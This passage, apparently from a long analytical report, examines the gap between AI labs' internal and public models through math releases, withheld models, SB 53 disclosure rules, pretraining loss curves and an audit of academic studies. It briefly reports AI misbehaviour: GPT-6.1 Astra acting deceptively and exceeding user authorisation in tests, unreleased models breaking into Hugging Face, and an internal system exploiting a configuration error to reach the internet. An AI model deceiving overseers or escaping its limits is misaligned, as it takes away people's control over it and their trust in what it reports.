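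International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis among the unconfirmed claims. The independent mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts.

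Those 17 make up 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because specialists had read only some of the papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also complains that OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, but nobody can calculate a success rate from the 372 families, because families don't correspond one-to-one with problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

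The manuscripts are limited evidence of the gap between internal and public models. OpenAI chose both sets of results, ten from Astra in August and hundreds from the newer model in October, and it may have tried many more problems the second time. The difference in counts therefore doesn't establish that the newer model is far better. A fair comparison would give both models the same problems and the same computing budget, and OpenAI has published no such comparison for these results.

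#### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released its model's output for two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI instead gave that 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, which later published the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem expressly excludes. If he is right, the announcement could be misleading even if all the code is valid.

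The same question applies to the most famous claim, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and one of the two people who dispute OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. TPR's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody had digested them. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that he did not yet understand the argument, but that a proof the computer accepts will very probably satisfy him too.

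International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that an independent project had begun running the code that day and had not finished. Experts also have to confirm that the code's final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof rests on no hidden assumption. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

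Alpöge did not say which Claude he had used. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) describes a timeline in his note that starts on 6 October, so some capable version was in use by then. Anthropic had been using an unreleased Claude on the Riemann hypothesis since at least the summer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August the company said it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. If the proof holds, Anthropic misjudged what its own model would achieve within three months.

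### Two models held back

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public, chiefly because of its skill at hacking. It gave the model only to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. In *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for not having enough computing power to serve the public. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve, however, reportedly took the danger seriously enough to warn large banks about the model.

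METR's later measurement, though imprecise, makes it unlikely that the model was mere marketing. A shortage of computing power could still explain why it was not released. The reason matters for predicting the gap, because new data centres can end a shortage, but a model that is too dangerous to release needs better safeguards first.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because of how it behaved, announcing the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what its user had authorised. But it also wrote better, handled complex jobs alone and gave up less easily, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI hopes to build later models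 on the same base model, so many of Astra's capabilities may still reach the public under another name.

### Reasons to think the gap is small

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the models in its labs were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. Her statement may have left something out. Three months later OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the company reported an average of 12% for GPT-4o, its best public model in June, and 74% for o1. It is not publicly known how much of that ability existed in June.

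Competition gives companies a strong reason to release the models they have built. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and a rival may release one that is just as good. The release of GPT-6 Astra illustrates this pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on the model, but customers began to receive it less than a month later.

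This argument has weakened since models became useful to the companies' own researchers. If METR is right that AI has caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, a model is worth building for the faster research alone, even if the company never releases it. Keeping it internal also prevents competitors from studying it.

Past rumours of hidden models are another reason for doubt. In late 2024 a popular theory was that Anthropic had finished a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and was secretly using it to train the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that no larger model had been involved in training Sonnet. Company staff have also made claims that turned out to be wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's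 *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Anyone who had raised their estimate of the frontier because of the rumour or the announcement would have had to lower it again.

### The Axios report of 24 November

The strongest public claim that the gap between internal and public models is now wide comes from the news site Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the internal models can be safely released. According to the sources, staff are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

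Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they are in a position to know that a debate is taking place. They are less useful for measuring the gap between internal and public models. The report names none of them and gives no benchmark score, date or task on which the internal models beat the public ones. "Far more powerful" could mean six months of progress or two years. People who are alarmed about a model are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who think it is a modest improvement. The many articles that repeated the story in the following days added no new sources for this claim.

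Mills cites evidence that anyone can examine, including the mathematics from both companies. Part of that is the Riemann proof, which she attributes to an unreleased "research" version of Claude. She also lists the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unreleased OpenAI models carried it out when a test went wrong, and outsiders learned something about the models' hacking skills as a result.

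In the replies she quotes, neither company disputes that its internal models are far ahead of its released ones. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. The lack of a denial is weak evidence of a large gap. A company that wanted to reassure the public could have denied the gap, but one that was about to sell a better model would have little reason to.

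OpenAI had confirmed part of the story six days earlier, on 18 November. It wrote that it now holds models back when it needs more time, and named GPT-6.1 Astra as one of them, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing models.

The gap at both companies was probably wider in November 2026 than when Murati spoke. More models are known to be awaiting release, and the companies now cite safety as a reason to wait. Outsiders cannot say how many points wider the gap is on any capability scale.

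### A gap in months and a gap in capability

As with the reporting lag, a delay of a given number of months means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 AECI points a year, a seven-month delay like GPT-4's leaves the public about 8 points behind. At the 26 points a year that METR's ratio implies, a company could halve that delay and still leave the public almost as far behind.

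A single large advance can also open a wide capability gap immediately. On the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the gap in months was zero, but the model was already about five months ahead of the company's trend.

A shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't improve, while the public models of OpenAI and its rivals do. At some point a released model will match it, and the capability gap will close even if Astra is never released. A model that one company withholds also need not mislead outsiders about the whole field if another company has released one as good.

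A pause can narrow or widen the gap between internal and public models. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Stopping training holds back internal models and gives public ones time to catch up. The gap widens if a developer stops releasing models but keeps training them.

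Some gaps between what a lab has built and what the public can use cannot be measured in months. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the restricted version of Mythos 5, users got the new model but could not use all of its capabilities. The gap also varies by subject. OpenAI's internal model may be years ahead of what the public has in mathematics but only slightly ahead at drafting a contract, and its published proofs are evidence only about its mathematical ability.

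### What developers must report about internal models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most specific rule. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do so every three months, unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The summary is about risk, so it need not state when the company finished a model, how the model scored or how much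 it speeds up research. The public does not see the summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, including incidents with models they have never released. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may never have had to report GPT-6.1 Astra's misleading behaviour, because it saw the behaviour in internal tests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

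Each large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages risks from internal use. It must also publish a transparency report on a new model when it deploys the model, which the act defines as making it available to others, unless mainly to develop or evaluate it. Offering Mythos Preview to 50 partners for security work would probably count as deployment. GPT-6.1 Astra needs no report because it stayed inside the company. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions as far as they can.

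SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who warn the authorities or their own managers of a serious danger, but it does not protect them for talking to journalists, as Axios's sources did.

The EU's AI Act covers internal models less directly. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 operations to train, which can be before training ends. But the act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market. Under one of its recitals, these duties should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that kept a model for its own research could argue that it did not have to tell the Commission about it.

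No law requires a company to identify the model behind a scientific result. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). With its October manuscripts, OpenAI published estimates of the computing power, figures on the problems it had attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name.

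## OpenAI's publication of its pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of log-perplexity, a measurement the company has long used to track its own progress. The chart starts with GPT-3.5 and ends with a model that OpenAI had not released. No law requires companies to disclose how their internal models score, and Hindustan Times noted that they usually treat such data as trade secrets. In his post on OpenAI's website, Pachocki conceded that competitors would now see more clearly where the company stands. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based on this measure and others, that none of them would cross until they could monitor their models better.

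### What the figures measure

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning, turn this base model into a system that can reason at length and follow instructions. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, describes only the base model. Testers run the model on held-out text, which it did not see in training, and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the loss is

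L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the loss L, is 1.07. Perplexity is e^L, or 2.9, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

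Pachocki gave approximate values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model that began resolving open mathematics problems. His post does not give the base of the logarithm, so the table assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning. Its last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
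|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Mathematics model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

If OpenAI used base 2 instead, the perplexities are 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69. In either base, the small differences per token compound over a passage. With natural logarithms, GPT-4 gives a typical 100-token stretch of the test text a probability about 3,000 (e^8) times as high as GPT-3.5 does. The mathematics model's probability is about 3 million (e^15) times as high as GPT-4's.

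### Flat for almost three years, then a steep fall

thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and put the break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the faster decline mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in small part to automation, though AI has made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models.

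*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's later reply to Pachocki, gives more precise losses of 0.761 for the released GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased model. That difference is a little over two months of progress at the 2026 pace, but would have been sixteen months at the earlier pace. If the unreleased model is one of those that Axios's sources called far more powerful two days later, its lead from pretraining alone was modest by current standards, though later training may have added to it.

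GPT-6.2 Astra also has the same pretraining figure as the mathematics model. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) guesses that the Navier–Stokes result came from either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, the public can already use a model with that pretraining, and any remaining gap in mathematics comes from later training and from how much computing power OpenAI spends on each problem.

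### What outsiders had already inferred

The shape of the chart did not surprise gw. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Attentive outsiders therefore knew about the flat stretch and the recovery. They also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models, but not how steep the recovery was or how far ahead the internal model had got.

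gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then drew on unused computing power. He criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving this possibility out. It is plausible because, if the loss had fallen evenly from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.761 in November 2026, it would have fallen by about 0.041 a year, only twice the rate before the break.

The chart is consistent with both a backlog, which would run out, and an acceleration driven by AI, which might continue. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under five months at the 2026 pace and in about eighteen months at the averaged pace.

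### Was there a pretraining plateau?

In late 2024, many people concluded that AI progress was stalling. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* based this claim on leaks about Orion, a forthcoming OpenAI model that employees reportedly considered a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been. It also cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had left the company and told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

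OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its loss was 0.876, about 0.03 lower than GPT-4's. This improvement was less than half as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So the leaks were accurate, and the essay was largely right about pretraining at OpenAI, where the loss stayed near GPT-4's level for most of the following year.

The essay's mistake was to treat pretraining as the whole of AI progress. It predicted that giving models time to think would matter far less than people expected. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took over. Capabilities therefore rose faster while OpenAI's loss was flat. The fall in loss in 2026 undermines the stronger claim that pretraining had reached a permanent limit, for instance because the companies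 had run out of good data.

Pretraining research can continue while the loss stays flat, because a developer can use better methods to reach the same loss with a cheaper model instead of lowering the loss. GPT-4o scored about the same as GPT-4, but OpenAI launched it at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, the version it was then selling. Someone looking only at the chart would miss that kind of progress.

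### Gains that the loss leaves out

Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer quantified the problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as the basis for a limit. The comparison below uses the loss and AECI values that 机器之心 reports from his post.

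| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, while the AECI rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their AECI scores were about 10 points apart. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

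Anyone who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025, and might have overreacted in 2026. METR's analysis allowed for a four- to tenfold acceleration in loss, according to 机器之心, but found no acceleration of that size in the ECI.

No one could predict future capabilities from the loss curve either. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that skills in hacking and mathematics would emerge at the loss values where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. thezvi adds that a low loss and a jump in mathematics may have coincided partly because everything about these models improves over time. Outsiders can therefore treat a falling loss as a warning that new abilities may appear, but they still have to test for them.

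Equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability either. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares a model's prediction accuracy to a person's reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. One reason is that text always contains some randomness, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.3, but more than half if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller falls in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so progress could be rapid even as the curve flattens.

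### A possible measurement artefact

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worried that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

The choice of text could produce such an artefact. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own codebase. If its 2026 models trained on more code, or on code closer in style and date to the snapshot, they would predict it better without improving as much at other things. Pachocki concedes a version of this point for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because he thinks their training data makes predicting code a poor proxy for their general ability. He chose the codebase because the numbers OpenAI relies on most today come from it.

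Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may also distort the chart. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice as many different tokens as GPT-4's, and thezvi passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually allows longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this text, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on the old scale, and OpenAI's pretraining would have improved noticeably in the years when the chart looks flat. The tokenizer changed in 2024, however, so the change cannot explain a steep fall in 2026.

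The best evidence that the fall is real comes from Anthropic, which measures loss on different text. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The loss fell about twice as fast in the second period as in the first, or about one and a half times as fast if Mythos Preview is dated to February, when Anthropic's staff began using it. Both companies' pretraining therefore seems to have sped up in 2026. But Anthropic's acceleration was much milder, which suggests that outsiders should not apply the sevenfold figure to the whole industry.

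### Comparing one developer with another

OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own test data and units, so only the shapes of their two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's figure of 0.225 therefore does not mean that its base models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's.

Microsoft could compare its base model directly with OpenAI's because it has access to OpenAI's evaluation set and uses the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, Microsoft's model is about four and a half months behind GPT-6.2 Astra in pretraining. Before these figures appeared, outsiders had no common scale for the two companies' base models. However, Microsoft measured its own model, and Suleyman called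 the company's access to the data a special case.

For other companies he suggested bits per byte, which divides a model's total error by the length of the text in bytes, a quantity that does not depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Here L is the loss per token in natural logarithms. Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes and its model has a loss of 0.76. An equally good model whose tokens average five bytes would have a loss of 0.95 on the same text, which looks much worse even though both losses equal 0.27 bits per byte.

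This formula corrects only for the tokenizer. Companies would still need to agree on a text that none of them had trained on, and a model whose training data resembled that text would still have an advantage. Patel and Han (2026) faced this difficulty in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they trained small models using data collections and model designs from different years. They could not compare the models by their loss on one fixed text, so they used ten easy benchmarks. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data improved computing efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the same holds for frontier models, the differences in data that make losses hard to compare are also a main source of progress.

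### Disclosure by other companies

Anthropic already had similar pretraining figures when Pachocki published OpenAI's. It had given METR's reviewers a range of pretraining metrics by October, according to uncutnews.ch. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report contained Anthropic's equivalent loss figures. He argued that these could not be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had disclosed its own.

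Securities law was another possible explanation. Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). thezvi pointed out that the quiet period after the share offering, which restricts the company's public statements, ran until 14 December. Investors might also sue over an important figure that was missing from the prospectus. He expected the curve no earlier than 14 December.

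Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI published its own. 机器之心 reports that he included AECI scores for three unreleased models, which let outsiders measure the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. The best internal model scored 186.3, and the best released one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The difference of 6.9 points is about three months of progress at 26 points a year, the pace implied by METR's findings.

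The same day, Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders had also erred in the other direction, often overestimating the computing power behind Anthropic's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's SB 53. An outsider who judged capability by the size of a training run would therefore have misjudged these models. Kaplan considers loss a much better guide.

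Pretraining loss could become a worse guide to progress if governments or companies adopt it as a limit. Kaplan warns that a developer could then make its loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, at almost no commercial cost because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss.

Google has still not published its curve. thezvi had called on the company to publish one in November, and others repeated the request after Anthropic's appeared. Researchers at Google DeepMind had commented on OpenAI's proposal, according to PYMNTS, but only to caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

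## Academic studies of language models

Doctors, teachers, lawyers and officials often learn what AI can do from academic studies, in which researchers give a model a set of medical cases or exam questions and report how well it did. Gringras and Salahshoor audited thousands of these studies to measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best publicly available models at the time.

### Selecting, dating and scoring the papers

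The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to 1 April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Claude", and found 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read each title and abstract and keep papers whose authors had tested at least one named model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law, coding or education, and had reported a numerical result. That left 18,574 papers. Two people coded a sample of 450 to check the model's readings. The search missed many papers that don't mention a language model in their title or abstract. It found an estimated 60% of the relevant papers in two large topics, and the models tested in the missing papers seem to be no closer to the frontier.

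If a team had tested several models, the audit counted only the most capable one. It also needed the date of the tests. If the full text gave a date, the audit used it. Otherwise it assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later. The gap is then

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the tested model

A team that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the best public model has a gap of 12.63 points.

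For the 12,668 papers whose model had an ECI score, the median gap between the tested model and the best public model was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The middle half of the gaps ranged from 1.12 to 16.72 points, and in 17% of the papers the researchers had tested the best public model available. Any lead that companies' internal models had over their public ones would add to these gaps.

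The gap between the public frontier and the models in the papers grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the models in the papers improved by only about 8.4 points a year. Because the lag was lengthening, someone who judged the pace of AI from this literature would have underestimated it by about a third.

The median gap fell from 12.63 points in 2023 to 2.21 in 2024, then rose to 14.01 from 2025 onwards. GPT-4 was the most common main model in papers from early 2024 until the third quarter of 2025. Using it probably kept many researchers near the frontier at first, but a year later it left them well behind.

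### Age, tier and settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts, the simplest of which is the age of the models tested. In 983 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, and the median gap was 29.35 points, more than the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. But only about a fifth of these papers name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others mention only "ChatGPT", without a version, and Gringras and Salahshoor assume they used the old model.

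Researchers may also choose a cheaper tier, for instance by testing GPT-4o mini when its larger sibling GPT-4o was available. Among the 4,014 papers for which a better sibling existed, a selection that guarantees a positive result, the median difference was 12.63 points. This median depends heavily on one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, because 2,588 of the papers involve it. The audit counts two models as siblings if they came out within 90 days of each other, and its table puts these two exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which would disqualify the pair and lower the median to 8.54.

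Studies also often omit the settings used in their tests. Among papers on models that can reason at length, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts report whether reasoning was switched on. Just 18.4% of full texts state when the tests took place, and 1.2% report every setting that applied to the model. An unreported setting was not necessarily a bad one, since the researchers may have turned reasoning on without mentioning it.

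These omissions matter more when the conclusion is about AI in general, because readers then have no specific model to look up. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class, and the odds that an abstract does so rise by 23% a year. The estimate corrects for mistakes by the model that read the abstracts. It would be 50.2% or 58.6% if based on only one human coder, depending on which one.

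### From 80.8% to 9.9%

The audit illustrates how these handicaps combine using SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems at its strongest settings. Gringras and Salahshoor then apply nine downgrades, each of which reduces the score to a fraction of the previous one. The running scores below are calculated from their fractions.

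| Downgrade | Change of model included in it | Fraction kept | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 | 0.90 | 72.7% |
| Tier | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 64.0% |
| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 33.9% |
| Tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 0.69 | 23.4% |
| Five others together | Not applicable | 0.42 | 9.9% |

The first three fractions come from direct measurements on this test. The others are estimates from the nearest public comparisons, and the final set-up is a stylised one that no particular team used.

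Multiplying the fractions assumes that the handicaps are independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor again call a simplification. They also offer an alternative in which each setting limits performance and only the lowest limit matters. If the harness set the lowest limit, the model would keep 53% of its score and still solve about 43% of the problems.

Each of the four named downgrades also swaps in a different and generally weaker model, so part of the loss attributed to settings in the table comes from the change of model. The illustration therefore does not show how much a given study's results would improve with better settings.

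### Papers with a known test date

Only 746 papers both state their test date and evaluate a model with an ECI score. Their median gap is 3.52 points, a third of the gap in the main result. Either the assumed test dates are wrong for many of the other papers, or these 746 are unusual.

The assumed delay has a large effect on both the gap and its growth:

| Assumed delay before publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
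|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The top row is closest to the gap a reader faces on the day a paper comes out. For the gap at the time of testing, a delay of 180 days is probably too short for journal articles, because it approximates the time between submission and publication, and researchers run their tests before they submit. A longer delay puts the tests when the frontier was lower, which makes the gap smaller. For preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review, 180 days may be too long.

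A delay of a year would bring the median close to 3.52, but this is impossible for many of the papers, because in 5,359 cases the tests would have taken place before the model existed. The audit moves those tests to the model's release date, which gives the smallest gap the paper could have. Wrong dates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The 746 papers look unusual. Medical researchers stated a test date in 28% of full texts and coding researchers in 5%. The odds of a stated date were three to five times as high for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as for models from other developers. The full texts that the audit could read also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and 2024 was the year with the small gap. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would help separate the two explanations. If their median rose to about 10 points, the assumed dates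 would explain the difference. If it stayed near 3.5, the difference would lie in the papers themselves.

The treatment of "ChatGPT" adds more uncertainty. In 1,897 of the papers, the main model is ChatGPT without a version, which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The full text names the actual model in 189 of these papers. Assuming GPT-3.5 Turbo had made the gap too large in 119 of the 189 and too small in none. Interpreting "ChatGPT" according to the date lowers the overall median to 9.01, and assuming that everyone used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, including models for paying users, lowers it to 2.21.

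The typical paper's best model trailed the public frontier under every assumption that Gringras and Salahshoor tried and on two other capability scales, so the direction of the result is secure. The size of the gap is uncertain and could be anywhere from 2 to 15 points.

### Slow publication or old models?

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Because the test dates were unknown, they measured the time from the release of the newest model named in each paper to the paper's publication. They could do this for 5,775 records, and the average rose from 4 months at the start of 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

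Some of this increase was predictable, because the models researchers keep using get three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using their 2023 mix of models, the lag would have reached almost 33 months. They moved to newer models, but only just over half as fast as needed to stop the lag from growing.

Randomised trials, usually the strongest kind of medical evidence, covered some of the oldest models. The median trial covered a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this lag to the choice of model, which researchers could change, rather than to the time trials take to run. They found that 62% of trials covered a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers about families that were still receiving new releases, trials lagged no further behind than other studies.

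One weakness of this argument is that sorting trials by whether the model family has since been discontinued hides some of the delay it is supposed to test for. If a team started a trial with ChatGPT in 2023, when its model was current, and published in 2025, the trial now counts as one of a discontinued family, even though the delay came from the two years the team took to run and publish it. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of current families.

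*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) closely examines 40 papers, chosen for variety and not at random. The newest model was a median of 395 days old in the journal articles and 56 days old in the preprints. Peer review is clearly not the only cause of the delay. One article came out three days after the journal accepted it, and its newest model was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 used models between 455 and 722 days old. Only three of the 40 teams had clearly repeated any of their tests with a successor model.

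### Old models and wrong conclusions

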